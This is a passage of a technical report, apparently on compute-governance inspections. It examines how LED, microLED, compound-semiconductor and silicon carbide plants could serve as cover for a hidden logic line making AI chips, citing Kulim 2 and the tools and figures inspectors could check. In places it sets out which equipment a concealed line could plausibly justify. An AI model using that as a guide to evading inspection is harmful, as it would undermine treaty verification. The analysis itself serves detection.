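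The term MOCVD in a tool list can mislead, because logic fabs also deposit thin films of titanium nitride from metal-organic gases, and some makers call those chambers MOCVD too. The LED reactors can be identified by their trimethylgallium supply. A hall full of reactors with that supply is good evidence that a plant makes LEDs, but it doesn't show what the plant's other halls contain.

### From sapphire disc to finished LED

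Sapphire is transparent, cheap for a crystal, and stable at growth temperatures. But its atomic spacing doesn't match that of GaN, so the first layers of GaN are full of defects. To limit them, the wafer supplier or the LED maker covers the sapphire with cones about 2 µm across, using one round of lithography and a plasma etch. The cones also scatter light that would otherwise stay trapped in the chip.

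The MOCVD reactor then grows 5 to 10 µm of new crystal on the wafer. Sapphire shrinks more than GaN on cooling, which can bow a 150 mm wafer by a tenth of a millimetre or more and make it poorly suited to a fine scanner's shallow focus. A further heating step makes the magnesium in the top p-type layer electrically active, and patterning can then begin.

Because sapphire is an insulator, the current has to enter and leave the chip on the same side. A chlorine plasma etches away 1 to 1.5 µm of crystal over part of each chip, down to the buried n-type layer, and leaves the rest as a raised mesa. The p-type GaN on top conducts poorly, so the plant covers the mesa with indium tin oxide, a transparent conductor, to spread the current without blocking the light. The plant then adds metal pads, which often contain gold. Many plants make the pads by lift-off, in which they pattern a layer of resist,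 evaporate metal over everything, and dissolve the resist to remove the unwanted metal. A coat of silicon dioxide protects the surface.

Grinding then thins the sapphire from about 1 mm to just over 0.1 mm. A laser weakens it along the lines between the chips, and a blade snaps it apart. A 150 mm wafer yields about 16,000 chips of 1 mm² each, which testers sort by colour and brightness. Some makers also peel the sapphire off with an ultraviolet laser and mount the LED on another base.

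Making an LED chip takes about five masks. The smallest features they print on the finished chip are 2 to 5 µm across, and an alignment error of 1 µm rarely matters. Cleanrooms range from a few thousand square metres to a few tens of thousands at the largest companies, and LED production tolerates far more dust than logic production does.

LEDinside puts the 2017 factory's total area at 100,000 square metres, which is ample space for a hidden hall. Imec, a Belgian research centre, develops leading-edge logic processes in about 12,000 square metres of cleanroom. The number of lithography tools would also do little to reveal logic production, because the LED factory would need many of them anyway. At 20,000 wafers a week and five masks each, it would print about 430,000 wafer layers a month, more than the 380,000 that a 90 nm logic line needs for 10,000 wafers. The plant's main tools are as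 follows.

| Tool | Job in an LED plant | Use to a logic line |
|---|---|---|
| MOCVD reactor | grows the GaN stack | none |
| Contact aligner, which holds the mask against the wafer | most patterning | none |
| i-line stepper, a simpler relative of the scanner | cones on sapphire, finer patterns | coarse implant and upper wiring layers, if the wafer size fits |
| Chlorine plasma etcher | mesa etch | could etch silicon or aluminium, but many hold trays of small wafers |
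| Plasma deposition of silicon dioxide | protective coat | insulator between wiring layers |
| Metal evaporator | contacts | none, as logic fabs sputter or plate their metals |
| Sputtering machine | indium tin oxide | some metal films, after a change of target and a thorough clean |
| Annealing furnace | activates magnesium, improves contacts | some anneals, if it has never held gold |
| Grinder and laser scriber | thinning, dicing | only after the logic wafer is finished |
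| Wet benches, pure water, gas scrubbers | cleaning and waste treatment | yes, with little change |

The table does not include several machines that a logic line needs. LED makers add dopants during growth, so most own no ion implanter. They seldom have furnaces for growing gate insulators, polishing machines for patterned wafers, or baths for copper wiring, and a KrF scanner would print far finer features than their products require.

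An ordinary LED plant would explain the site and services of a separate silicon line, but not its tools. Orders for implanters, polishers and scanners in the plant's name would each look odd. The LED line itself could not also make silicon logic, because its wafers are too small, its patterning tools are about a hundred times too coarse for 28 nm logic, and its gallium and gold could damage the silicon transistors.

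### Kulim 2

MicroLEDs weaken that conclusion. A microLED is an LED at most a few tens of micrometres across, small enough to serve as a single coloured dot in a screen. Screens need enormous numbers of them, so makers have a strong reason to adopt the methods and wafer sizes of silicon chip plants.

ams OSRAM, an Austrian-German maker of LEDs and optical sensors, set out to do this at Kulim, in northern Malaysia. Evertiq's *MIDA to support ams OSRAM in Malaysia* dates the ground-breaking to 2022 and describes the plant as the company's first fully automated factory for microLEDs on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers. It stands beside the 2017 plant, and the trade press knows it as Kulim 2. A 200 mm wafer has 1.8 times the area of a 150 mm one. In February 2023 ams OSRAM (2023) announced that two AIXTRON reactor models had passed its tests on 200 mm wafers. One of them loads wafers from cassettes without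 human hands, as machines in silicon fabs do.

The company then needed cash, so in October 2023 it sold the building to three Malaysian funds for 2 billion ringgit (about €400 million) and rented it back for ten years. The sale covered only the building's "primary and secondary structures", and the company kept the manufacturing equipment (ams OSRAM, 2023). PNB, a state-linked asset manager, and two pension funds each took a third (PNB, 2023). *After losing major customer, Osram scales back micro LED dream* (Singh, 2024) reports that ams OSRAM promised to buy the building back after ten years, so the deal worked much like a loan secured on a factory.

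Four months later the main customer pulled out. *ams Osram hit by major microLED cancellation*, on the trade site Optics.org, reports that the customer was believed to be Apple, which wanted the microLEDs for its watches, and that the company had expected to spend €800 million on the site. The shares fell by more than 40 per cent. In April 2024 ams OSRAM put the cost of leaving the business at €700 million, with more than 500 jobs affected. *ams Osram firms up microLED exit plan* (2024) reports that the company was still fitting out the plant at the time.

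Aldo Kamper, the chief executive of ams OSRAM, hoped to pass the lease to another company. TradingView's *AMS Osram books $750 mln charge after client cancels Malaysia project* reports that he told analysts he had received "at least 10 cold calls". He expected a deal in 2025. LEDinside reported that a debt plan of April 2025 still included disposing of the plant, and in February 2026 the company was still working on "a solution" for the lease (ams OSRAM, 2026). In its results of 13 November 2026, ams OSRAM valued the lease liability at €462 million, up from €422 million a year before.

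Instead of selling Kulim 2, ams OSRAM agreed on 25 November 2026 to reserve part of the plant's capacity for Samsung Display, the Korean screen maker. In return, Samsung Display will pay for several years of joint work on much smaller microLEDs and invest €210 million in new ams OSRAM shares. Hwang (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that the 9.1 per cent stake will make Samsung Display the largest shareholder. Mass production still depends on technical and commercial milestones.

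Nothing in this history suggests concealment. Stock exchange rules required the company to disclose most of it, and a treaty body could have followed it without visiting the plant. But Kulim 2, a large 200 mm chip plant, had no main product for almost three years, and a change of use would have been easy to arrange and explain. A privately held or state-owned company would have published much less. Inspectors who reviewed plants only when they opened would have classified Kulim 2 as an LED plant and missed the period that deserved attention.

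### What a microLED plant would explain

The new LEDs are to have about a hundredth of the area of today's separately cut microLEDs, which makes them about ten times narrower. Hwang mentions a Samsung watch prototype with some 700,000 LEDs, each no more than 30 µm across. Shrinking those tenfold gives LEDs of 3 µm or less, with contacts of perhaps 1 µm and alignment errors that must stay within a few tenths of a micrometre. An i-line scanner, which prints features of 220 to 350 nm, can easily do this. A plant could easily justify a KrF scanner for still smaller LEDs, such as those for smart glasses. It would have difficulty justifying a dry ArF scanner, and even more difficulty justifying an immersion ArF scanner, which is a 300 mm tool.

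A microLED plant can also plausibly buy better air filtration and more inspection equipment than a lamp factory, because one bad LED can spoil a screen. Etching damages the sides of an LED, and the sides make up a large share of the crystal in a very small one. Makers seal the sides with atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time. Logic fabs use the same process to make gate insulators. ams OSRAM installed an atomic layer deposition tool from the Finnish firm Picosun for LED work.

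Silicon wafers would also attract less notice at a plant that bonds LEDs to silicon chips. Some LED arrays, including those in ams OSRAM's pixelated headlamps, sit directly on a silicon chip that switches each pixel. A plant making such arrays would have good reason to hold finished CMOS wafers, and to own polishing machines and copper plating baths, because bonding needs very flat surfaces and metal joints. ams OSRAM has not announced that Kulim 2 will do this bonding. If a microLED plant does, inspectors should ask which foundry made the silicon wafers and check the number received against that foundry's shipping records.

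ams OSRAM's *A clear path towards sustainable manufacturing* describes a design for Kulim 2 that puts epitaxy and chip production in separate spaces, so a second closed hall would look normal. The Samsung work will fill only part of the plant. ams OSRAM expects the programme to bring in high double-digit millions of euros a year, while a full Kulim 2 might earn low single-digit billions by the mid-2030s. Smaller LEDs could make the plant harder to fill. With one LED every 5 µm, a 200 mm wafer would hold more than a billion, enough for about 1,800 watch screens like the prototype before losses. Television screens would use far more LEDs, but that market barely exists. Hwang cites a forecast from the research firm Omdia of $105 million in worldwide microLED display sales for 2026, and adds that Omdia sharply cut its longer-term shipment forecast in October. Low sales from a plant like this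 would therefore not be evidence of a hidden business.

Electricity use may be a better check. ams OSRAM says that efficient design will save about 11.5 GWh a year and cut the plant's carbon emissions by around 10 per cent. If the saving is also about 10 per cent of electricity use, a full Kulim 2 would use about 100 GWh a year, an average of 12 megawatts. An efficient fab uses roughly 1 to 2 MWh per 7 nm wafer, so 600 wafers a month would average 0.8 to 1.6 megawatts. A small line would need several times that, because its pumps and air handling run even when no wafers are being processed. That load could go unnoticed in a busy LED plant but should show in the meter readings of a quiet one.

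### Whether the tools would fit

Kulim 2 would hide a separate logic line much better than a sapphire LED plant would. The company could explain most of the equipment for a 200 mm line at 130 nm. It would still need a cover story for furnaces that grow gate insulators and for ion implanters, though some researchers use implanters to isolate neighbouring microLEDs. A stock of 30 or more photomasks for one product would also be hard to pass off as LED work. The cover fails for a line at 28 nm or finer, because making microLEDs on 200 mm wafers requires neither an immersion scanner nor any other 300 mm tool. An owner could announce a move to 300 mm microLEDs, but the scanner would still print far finer features than the product needed, and inspectors should treat the announcement as a reason to visit.

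If a plant makes logic on the same line as LEDs, its declared tools limit how advanced that logic can be. An i-line scanner can make logic down to about 250 nm. Nvidia's GeForce 256 of 1999, made on a slightly finer 220 nm process, had 17 million transistors on 139 mm². At that density and a 60 per cent yield, matching the transistors in one H100 would take about 35 wafers of 200 mm. With a KrF scanner and a 130 nm process, at the density of Nvidia's GeForce FX 5800 (125 million transistors on 199 mm²), it would take about seven. If Kulim 2 used 10,000 wafer starts a month for 130 nm logic, and kept gallium out of the shared machines, it would make as many transistors each month as there are in about 1,500 H100s, though the chips would use far more electricity.

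## Gallium arsenide and indium phosphide plants

LED plants rarely print anything narrower than a couple of micrometres, but a few GaAs and InP plants make transistor gates as narrow as 25 nm, slightly finer than the gates in 28 nm logic. The tool that draws those gates is far too slow for logic production, so an inspector who ranked plants by their finest feature would mostly waste the visits to these. A better and more recent reason to watch them is that demand for optical links between AI chips is pushing InP makers towards larger wafers and deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, the KrF and ArF classes that logic lines also use.

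### What the plants make

Electrons travel several times faster in GaAs than in silicon, and an undoped GaAs wafer barely conducts, so radio signals lose little energy in it. These properties suit GaAs to a phone's power amplifier, which drives the antenna, and to the switches that connect the antenna to different circuits. GaAs also emits light, and some plants use it to make VCSELs, tiny lasers that shine straight up from the wafer.

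InP plants make lasers, modulators and detectors for light at 1,310 and 1,550 nm, which suits glass fibre best. These parts go into optical transceivers, the modules at each end of a fibre that turn electrical signals into light and back. GaAs lasers serve data-centre links only up to about 100 m, according to figures from the research firm Yole Group in Compound Semiconductor's *AI optics*, so longer links need InP.

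A hidden line for AI chips in a gallium arsenide (GaAs) or indium phosphide plant would be a silicon line, because GaAs is poorly suited to large logic chips. Holes move about twenty times more slowly than electrons in GaAs, so p-type transistors are weak, and the material has no natural oxide good enough to insulate a gate. Large GaAs logic chips therefore waste power even when idle. Cray Computer Corporation did build a GaAs supercomputer, the Cray-3, but delivered only one, in 1993.

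### A radio transistor, step by step

The high-electron-mobility transistor (HEMT) has the finest gates of any GaAs transistor. The plant first grows the transistor's layers on the wafer, either by MOCVD or by evaporating the elements in a vacuum. From the bottom up, the layers are a buffer, a channel of indium gallium arsenide about 12 nm thick, a barrier of aluminium gallium arsenide containing a thin sheet of silicon dopant, and a heavily doped GaAs cap. Electrons from the dopant fall into the channel and move along it without hitting the dopant atoms they left behind.

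Next the plant isolates each transistor from its neighbours, either by etching or by damaging the crystal between them with ions. A GaAs plant may therefore own an ion implanter, which few LED plants have. To make the source and drain contacts, the plant evaporates gold, germanium and nickel, removes the excess by lift-off, and briefly heats the wafer to about 400 °C. For the gate, it opens a narrow slot in the resist, etches away the cap beneath it, and evaporates titanium, platinum and gold into the slot. The finished gate is mushroom-shaped in cross-section, with a narrow foot that makes the transistor fast and a wide head that keeps the gate's resistance low.

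The plant finishes the front with a coat of silicon nitride, capacitors, resistors, and two or three layers of thick gold wiring. It then glues the wafer face down to a carrier, grinds it from about 0.65 mm to 0.1 mm or less, etches holes through it from the back and plates them with gold. These holes connect the transistors to a metal sheet that serves as the electrical ground. A longer path to ground would add inductance, and at 30 GHz even 0.1 nanohenries has an impedance of 19 ohms, enough to spoil an amplifier.

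Most phone power amplifiers use a different GaAs transistor, in which current runs vertically and the smallest features are 1 to 2 µm, large enough for an i-line machine to print easily.

### An indium phosphide laser, step by step

A laser for long fibre links must emit a single wavelength. In a distributed feedback (DFB) laser, the usual type, a grating fixes it. This is a row of fine ridges buried along the laser, which reflects only light that matches its spacing:

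spacing = wavelength / (2 × refractive index)

The spacing is about 205 nm for 1,310 nm light and a refractive index of 3.2, so each ridge is about 100 nm wide. A 0.1 nm error in the spacing shifts the emitted wavelength by more than 0.6 nm.

The plant grows an n-type layer, a stack of light-emitting layers a few nanometres thick, and a layer for the grating. It takes the wafer out of the reactor, etches the grating a few tens of nanometres deep, and puts the wafer back to bury the grating under new InP. Some designs require another round of growth in the reactor. The plant then etches a ridge about 2 µm wide to guide the light, covers it with an insulator, opens a slot along the top and adds a gold contact.

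After the wafer is thinned and its back is coated with metal, a machine scratches the edge and snaps the wafer into bars. InP splits along flat crystal planes, and the split faces become the mirrors at the two ends of each laser. This also makes the wafers easy to break by accident.

### Against a logic line

| | GaAs or InP plant | Logic line |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | 50 to 150 mm, brittle, often moved by hand or in trays | 300 mm silicon, moved by robots |
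| Metal | gold, evaporated or plated | copper and tungsten |
| Patterning the metal | lift-off | trenches, filled and polished flat |
| Gate | metal directly on the crystal | metal over an insulator about 2 nm thick |
| Holes through the wafer | gold-lined, after thinning to 0.1 mm or less | few; copper-filled ones occur mainly in stacked memory and packaging |
| Separating chips | splitting along crystal planes, for lasers | saw or laser |

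Lift-off suits gold, which is difficult to etch, but it leaves flakes and ragged edges that would ruin a chip with billions of wires. A logic line could therefore use little of the metal equipment, and much of the other equipment fits only small wafers. Sharing a line would also be difficult because gold, arsenic and indium harm silicon transistors. A GaAs plant could more easily serve as cover for a separate silicon line. WIN Semiconductors in Taiwan, the largest contract maker of GaAs chips, had a capacity of around 40,000 wafers of 150 mm a month in the early 2020s. That equals the area of about 10,000 wafers of 300 mm, so a plant of that size would explain a large building and heavy use of power and water.

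### Why a 25 nm gate doesn't make a logic plant

In 2015 the US defence company Northrop Grumman demonstrated a 1-terahertz amplifier built from InP transistors with 25 nm gates. Plants usually draw gates this fine with an electron beam. JEOL USA's *JEOL Electron Beam Lithography System* lists the production of field-effect transistors, which include HEMTs, among the uses of the company's writers. The machine steers a focused beam across the resist and exposes the pattern spot by spot, without a mask. It can draw narrower lines than any immersion scanner can print in one exposure, but it is much slower, since a scanner exposes a whole chip in a fraction of a second.

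A simple formula gives the minimum writing time:

time = dose × exposed area / beam current

The dose is the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. For ZEP, a common resist for fine work, TNFC's *ZEP Resist* (2025), a guide from a University of Toronto laboratory, gives about 250 microcoulombs (µC) per cm² at the usual 100 kV. EPFL, a Swiss university, gives 160 to 400 µC per cm² for a similar resist. The writer at Cornell University described in NNCI's *JEOL 9500*, for example, accepts 300 mm wafers and has a maximum current of 100 nanoamperes (nA).

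If a dense logic layer needs exposure over 40 per cent of a 300 mm wafer's 707 cm², an electron beam must deliver 0.071 coulombs at a dose of 250 µC/cm². At a beam current of 100 nA, that takes 707,000 seconds, or about eight days. ASML rates its NXT:2050i immersion scanner at 295 wafers an hour, or 12 seconds each, which is nearly 60,000 times faster.

Eight days is also an underestimate. Cornell's machine places at most 100 million spots a second, so at full current each spot carries enough charge to expose a square 20 nm wide, which is as wide as the lines in advanced logic. Georgia Tech's *PMMA ZEP520 resist comparison summary* describes a test with 100 nm lines and spots 8 nm apart. Cornell's machine could use no more than 16 nA at that spacing, and the logic layer would take 51 days.

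| Job | Area exposed | Current | Beam time per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEMT gates, 150 mm wafer | 0.01% | 2 nA | 40 minutes |
| Laser gratings, 100 mm wafer | 0.8% | 10 nA | 4.5 hours |
| Dense logic layer, 300 mm wafer | 40% | 100 nA | 8 days |
| Same layer, spots 8 nm apart | 40% | 16 nA | 51 days |

The first row assumes a 4 mm² radio chip with gates 100 nm wide and 4 mm long in total. The second assumes lasers measuring 0.3 by 1 mm, each with a grating 5 µm wide. Both jobs are practical because the fine pattern covers so little of the wafer.

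Dense patterns are also harder for an electron beam to draw well, and a lone gate is close to the easiest case. JEOL USA explains that electrons scatter in the resist and the wafer and expose the area around the spot, so neighbouring lines blur one another unless software corrects the dose. *A comparative study of resists and lithographic tools* (2017) likewise found that electron beams perform better on isolated structures than on dense ones.

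A more sensitive resist would shorten the job, but the dose can only be cut so far because electrons arrive at random. If a feature receives N electrons on average, the actual number varies by about 1/√N. Liu, Tran and colleagues, in *Multiple Columns for High Throughput Complementary E-Beam Lithography (CEBL)*, a 2012 paper from the US firm Multibeam, calculated that the dose to a 16 nm square varies by 5.6 per cent at 20 µC/cm². Keeping the variation to 2.5 per cent takes 100 µC/cm², or about 1,600 electrons per square.

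To speed up writing, Liu and colleagues proposed placing 88 small beam columns over one wafer, each carrying 25 nA, for a total of 2.2 microamperes. An immersion scanner would print long parallel lines, and the beams would only cut them where the circuit needed gaps. The cuts cover about 3 per cent of the wafer, and the team expected to process close to five wafers an hour. A hidden production line that worked this way would still need the scanner.

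Without a scanner, the same array would take about three and a half hours to write a dense layer at 100 µC/cm². That is far too slow for large-scale production, but a 7 nm line would be worth hiding even at 100 wafers a month. If 30 layers on each wafer needed fine lines, the line would have to write 3,000 layers a month, which would occupy about 800 machines like Cornell's, or about 15 of the multi-column kind, running continuously. The estimate counts only beam time and assumes that the array could align one layer with the next.

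A few single-beam electron-beam writers are ordinary in a radio or laser plant, but inspectors should give several multi-beam writers the same attention as an immersion scanner. Multibeam now sells a tool in its *MBX-300* line that it says runs at "production-relevant throughput levels". The tool accepts materials other than silicon, so a compound semiconductor plant could plausibly order one.

### Larger wafers and new plants for AI data centres

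Yole expects annual revenue from laser and other optical chips for AI to rise from $2.3 billion in 2025 to $43.5 billion in 2031, with almost all of the growth in InP. Two US companies, Lumentum and Coherent, hold most of the world's InP capacity (James, *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*, 2026). Nvidia has put $2 billion into each, but supply was still about 30 per cent short of customers' needs in July 2026. In November, the chip designer Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum in a deal that values Lumentum at $115 billion (Compound Semiconductor, *Marvell to acquire Lumentum*, 2026).

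Yole estimates that 80 per cent of lasers produced in 2026 are made on wafers of 50, 75 or 100 mm. Coherent already makes lasers on 150 mm wafers in Sherman, Texas, and Järfälla, Sweden. The Sherman expansion will double the production space and quadruple wafer capacity, according to Compound Semiconductor's *$50m Chips Act funding for Coherent InP fab expansion*. Yole expects 150 mm wafers to account for 93 per cent of spending on InP wafers by 2031, up from 36 per cent now. InP is brittle, and large crystals of it are hard to grow without defects. The extra wafer area is worthwhile only if yields remain good through the later growth steps and tests.

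Some of the new capacity comes from plants that used to make radio chips. Lumentum bought a site in Greensboro, North Carolina, from Qorvo, and Nokia bought a 150 mm fab in Chandler, Arizona, from NXP. These conversions are open, but they could make an inspectorate's list of declared products for such plants out of date within a year or two.

Even busy plants process few wafers. Sivers, a Swedish company, is spending $30 million to raise its Glasgow plant's output to more than 100 million lasers a year, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Sivers invests $30m to expand Scottish InP fab*. If each laser takes 0.3 mm² and half of them work, a 100 mm wafer yields about 13,000 working lasers, and the plant needs about 640 wafers a month.

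Inspectors could use a laser plant's InP wafer purchases and export licences to estimate the most it could make. The wafers are expensive, at roughly $4,000 for a 150 mm one, and China has required government approval for every InP shipment since February 2025. Acid, gas and electricity use far above what the purchased wafers need would call for an explanation.

### A reason to own deep-ultraviolet scanners

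An i-line scanner is too coarse to print a 100 nm grating. A KrF scanner comes close, and a dry ArF scanner can print one easily. A laser maker can therefore justify a scanner that would look strange in an LED plant, as long as it can handle the company's wafers.

TNO, the Netherlands' applied research organisation, began building an InP line for 150 mm wafers in Eindhoven in March 2026. It will make photonic chips, which combine lasers, modulators and detectors in one circuit. TNO puts the total investment at €153 million over five years, partly from the EU Chips Act. In June ASML agreed to use i-line and DUV scanners there (Semiconductor Today, *TNO and ASML join forces to scale European photonic chip manufacturing*, 2026). ASML will use them for joint research and to show its equipment to customers (van Gerven, *ASML partners with TNO on photonic chip pilot line*, 2026). Once the line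 works, an InP plant anywhere will be able to credibly justify owning a DUV scanner by saying it bought the same equipment TNO uses.

Such a scanner would still fall well short of what 28 nm logic requires. MEMS Exchange's *ASML 5500/950B 193 nm Stepper* describes an ArF machine for 150 mm wafers, and GlobalSpec lists a later machine in the same PAS 5500 series as suitable for 90 nm production. At 90 nm, an H100's worth of transistors would take about 5.4 wafers of 150 mm, so a plant that used the Glasgow plant's estimated 640 wafers a month entirely for logic would make about 120 H100s' worth of transistors a month. It would also struggle to get the rest of its equipment, because toolmakers built most other 90 nm tools for 200 and 300 mm wafers.

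The number of scanners matters too. At ten masks per wafer, 640 wafers a month need 6,400 exposures, which one scanner running at 100 wafers an hour would finish in under three days. A laser plant can therefore be expected to have an idle scanner, but having a third or fourth is unusual unless the plant is far larger than Glasgow.

Some machines labelled "DUV" can't print logic circuits. Compound Semiconductor's *Eulitha ramps tool deliveries for InP lasers* reports that Eulitha, a Swiss toolmaker, makes DUV machines for printing laser gratings and has sold out its capacity until the middle of 2028. Its chief executive said that customers would otherwise have had to buy "tens of e-beam tools". The machines shine light through a periodic mask to form repeating images of the mask, and move the wafer through those images during the exposure. This prints gratings and similar repeating patterns,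 but not logic circuits. Customs records that mention only DUV lithography would not distinguish these machines from scanners, so inspectors need the model number.

### Lasers on 300 mm silicon

Intel has taken another route to larger wafers. In October 2026 it claimed to have the only high-volume fab able to deliver InP silicon photonics on 300 mm wafers, according to Hsiao's *Intel says it is the only high-volume fab for 12-inch InP* (2026). These wafers are almost certainly silicon, although Compound Semiconductor's *Intel unveils photonics roadmap* describes them as InP. Intel's established process patterns a waveguide and a grating in a 300 mm silicon wafer, then bonds small pieces of InP on top and processes them into lasers, according to Compound Semiconductor's *VOLUME 27 ISSUE VIII 2021* (2021). The fine patterning is therefore done in the silicon, before the InP is bonded. In 2022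 Intel said that it made such lasers in a high-volume CMOS fab with the same lithography as its other 300 mm wafers, and that their wavelengths were more uniform than those of lasers from 75 or 100 mm III-V fabs.

For an inspector, a silicon photonics plant is a silicon fab that handles some InP. Waveguides with rough edges leak light, so makers have a legitimate reason to use ArF scanners, including immersion ones. Modulators need implanted dopants, detectors often need germanium epitaxy, and the circuits need metal wiring. A company with no logic business could therefore announce a 300 mm silicon photonics fab and justify most of the equipment of an older logic line, as well as immersion scanners, which it couldn't justify for an ordinary GaAs or InP plant.

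A company could sell a product that combines indium phosphide (InP) and silicon chips without making the silicon itself. SMART Photonics, an InP chip maker in Eindhoven, and GlobalFoundries, a large silicon foundry, announced a joint service in September 2026 in which each supplies its own material, according to Semiconductor Today's *SMART Photonics partners with GlobalFoundries to offer first open access foundry*. An InP firm that insists on its own immersion scanner should be able to explain why it can't buy the silicon part. Inspectors could also ask for its photomasks. A photonic chip needs fine printing in only a few layers, and its waveguides are hundreds of nanometres wide. Dozens of fine masks for one product, or a process for gate insulators 2 nm thick in a plant whose chips contain no transistors, would point to logic production.

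## Silicon carbide power plants and their move to 200 mm wafers

Silicon carbide (SiC) plants resemble silicon fabs more closely than LED or laser plants do, because their main product is a transistor with a silicon dioxide insulator and a polysilicon gate, as in older silicon chips. Making it takes ion implanters, oxidation furnaces and plasma etchers, and the chip maker X-FAB processes SiC and silicon wafers on the same line. An SiC plant could therefore account for many of the tools a hidden logic line needs. It has still been poor cover because its patterns are coarse and its wafers have been small, but SiC plants are now moving from 150 to 200 mm wafers.

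### How a plant makes an SiC transistor

The usual product is the MOSFET, which has an insulated gate like a logic transistor's but carries current vertically, from a source on the front of the wafer to a drain on the back. When the switch is off, a lightly doped layer beneath the source has to hold back the full voltage. If the electric field falls steadily from its peak to zero across that layer, then

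layer thickness = 2 × voltage / peak field

SiC can withstand a peak field of roughly 240 volts per µm, so a 1,200-volt switch needs a layer about 10 µm thick. Silicon would need a layer about ten times as thick, which would waste far more power whenever the switch was on.

Growing the crystal is slow. A supplier heats SiC powder past 2,000 °C until it turns to vapour, which crystallises on a seed, and Kamiński, Król and colleagues (2024), in *The Overview of Silicon Carbide Technology*, put the time for one crystal at several days. The supplier slices it into wafers, and either the supplier or the device plant adds the 10 µm layer by epitaxy at about 1,600 °C. The Catania laboratories whose work appears in *High-Voltage 4H-SiC PiN Diodes* fed their reactor trichlorosilane and ethylene (4H is the crystal arrangement that power devices use). The overall reaction is

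2 SiHCl₃ + C₂H₄ → 2 SiC + 6 HCl

At 60 µm an hour, an SiC epitaxy reactor grows a 10 µm layer in ten minutes. Silicon epitaxy machines can't do this because they run several hundred degrees cooler, and SiC reactors run too hot for silicon, which melts at 1,414 °C.

Next the plant implants aluminium to make p-type regions and nitrogen to make n-type ones. Dopants hardly diffuse in SiC, so the plant can't implant them near the surface and drive them deeper with heat, as silicon plants can. It has to implant the ions at their final depth, often in several rounds at different energies. At room temperature, damage from a heavy dose can build up until the crystal becomes so disordered that later heating can't repair it. The plant therefore heats the wafer during implantation. Kamiński and colleagues give about 500 °C as a typical temperature, and *Study of Carrier Mobilities in 4H-SiC MOSFETS Using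 Hall Analysis* reports using 700 °C. Photoresist would char at these temperatures, so the plant masks the wafer with metal or oxide. The machine is a silicon implanter with a heated wafer holder and a source of aluminium ions.

As in silicon, the implanted atoms need an anneal to become active, but in SiC it takes about half an hour at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, and heavier doses need more. Silicon atoms would evaporate from the bare surface at that heat, so the plant first covers the wafer with carbon, usually by spinning on photoresist and baking it. Even then, many of the implanted atoms stay inactive. Spera, Corso and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of high temperature annealing (T > 1650°C)*, annealed aluminium-implanted SiC at 1,675 to 1,825 °C and found that 39 to 56 per cent of the aluminium became active. The anneal furnace is the clearest example of an SiC-only tool, because a silicon wafer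 would melt at its normal setting.

Many newer designs place the gate inside a trench, which planar (flat) designs don't have, so that the transistors fit closer together. To cut the trench, an etcher uses a coil above the wafer to create a dense plasma, whose ions and reactive gases remove SiC through openings in a hard mask. Silicon fabs have the same type of etcher, but SiC has stronger bonds and needs different gases and settings.

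Silicon carbide devices, like silicon ones, can use silicon dioxide as the gate insulator. SiC oxidises to silicon dioxide in a hot furnace, and the carbon leaves as gas. The oxide forms slowly. The Hall analysis team took ten hours at 1,150 °C to grow 55 to 60 nm, then held the wafers in nitric oxide at 1,175 °C for two more. The nitric oxide repairs the boundary between oxide and crystal, where defects trap electrons. *Processing issues in SiC and GaN power devices technology* (Roccaforte, Greco and Fiorenza, 2020) reports the effect on channel mobility, the speed electrons reach in a given field. Mobility is typically below 5 to 10 cm² per volt-second without treatment, and nitrogen treatments at 1,000 to 1,300 °C raise it to between 25 and 50. Silicon furnaces can reach the lower part of that temperature range.

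The plant then uses ordinary silicon processes to deposit a polysilicon gate and an insulating layer, open contact holes, briefly heat the contact metal to about 1,000 °C and cover the front with thick aluminium.

Finally, the plant thins the wafer, because the current has to pass through its full thickness. SiC wafers have a resistivity of about 0.02 ohm-centimetres, so a wafer left at its usual 0.35 mm would add 0.7 milliohms to the resistance of a one-square-centimetre chip. The total for a chip of that size is 2.5 milliohms or less in a foundry process from the Korean firm DB HiTek, according to Compound Semiconductor's *DB HiTek qualifies 200mm 1.2kV SiC MOSFET process*, so an unthinned wafer would account for more than a quarter of it. Grinding the wafer to 0.1 mm cuts its contribution to 0.2 milliohms. The plant then sputters metal onto the back and heats it with a laser, which forms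 a good contact without melting the aluminium on the front.

| Step | Temperature for SiC | Silicon logic counterpart | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epitaxy | about 1,600 °C | silicon or silicon-germanium, below about 1,150 °C | SiC only |
| Implantation | 500 to 700 °C | mostly near room temperature | adapted silicon implanter |
| Activation anneal | 1,600 to 1,800 °C, half an hour | around 1,000 °C, about a second | SiC only |
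| Trench etch | near room temperature | silicon trench etch | adapted silicon etcher |
| Gate oxide and nitric oxide anneal | 1,000 to 1,300 °C | 800 to 1,000 °C | adapted silicon furnace |
| Polysilicon gate | about 600 °C | the same | standard silicon |
| Lithography | room temperature | the same, with finer patterns | standard silicon, with changed wafer handling |
| Front contact anneal | about 1,000 °C, a few minutes | rapid anneals at similar temperatures | standard silicon |
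| Aluminium wiring | below 400 °C | the same at old nodes, copper at newer ones | standard silicon |
| Thinning | room temperature | only after the logic wafer is finished | adapted grinder with diamond wheels |
| Back metal and laser anneal | about 1,000 °C at the back surface | none | power-device equipment |

### X-FAB in Lubbock

In 2013 the German foundry group X-FAB began adapting its 150 mm silicon CMOS plant in Lubbock, Texas, to run SiC as well. In Compound Semiconductor's *X-FAB*, Andy Wilson, the company's director of strategic business development, said that equipment already on the CMOS line could support around 90 per cent of the SiC production processes.

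That is the best published estimate of how much SiC processing a silicon line can do, but it is based on process steps, not on machines or cost. In 2013 the tools for the remaining steps were too expensive for X-FAB to justify. It sent hot implantation and annealing to outside firms until 2015, when PowerAmerica, a US government-backed programme, offered matching funds. X-FAB then bought a high-temperature anneal furnace, a grinder, a sputtering machine for the back of the wafer and a laser annealer. It added the hot implanter last, in time for the volume production it planned for 2017. The plant did not need an epitaxy reactor at that stage because it bought wafers with the epitaxial layer already grown.

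X-FAB also had to convert its shared steppers, resist coaters and deposition machines, because SiC wafers were about half as thick as silicon ones. The sensors in automated handling equipment had to change too, because they were designed to detect opaque wafers and SiC is translucent.

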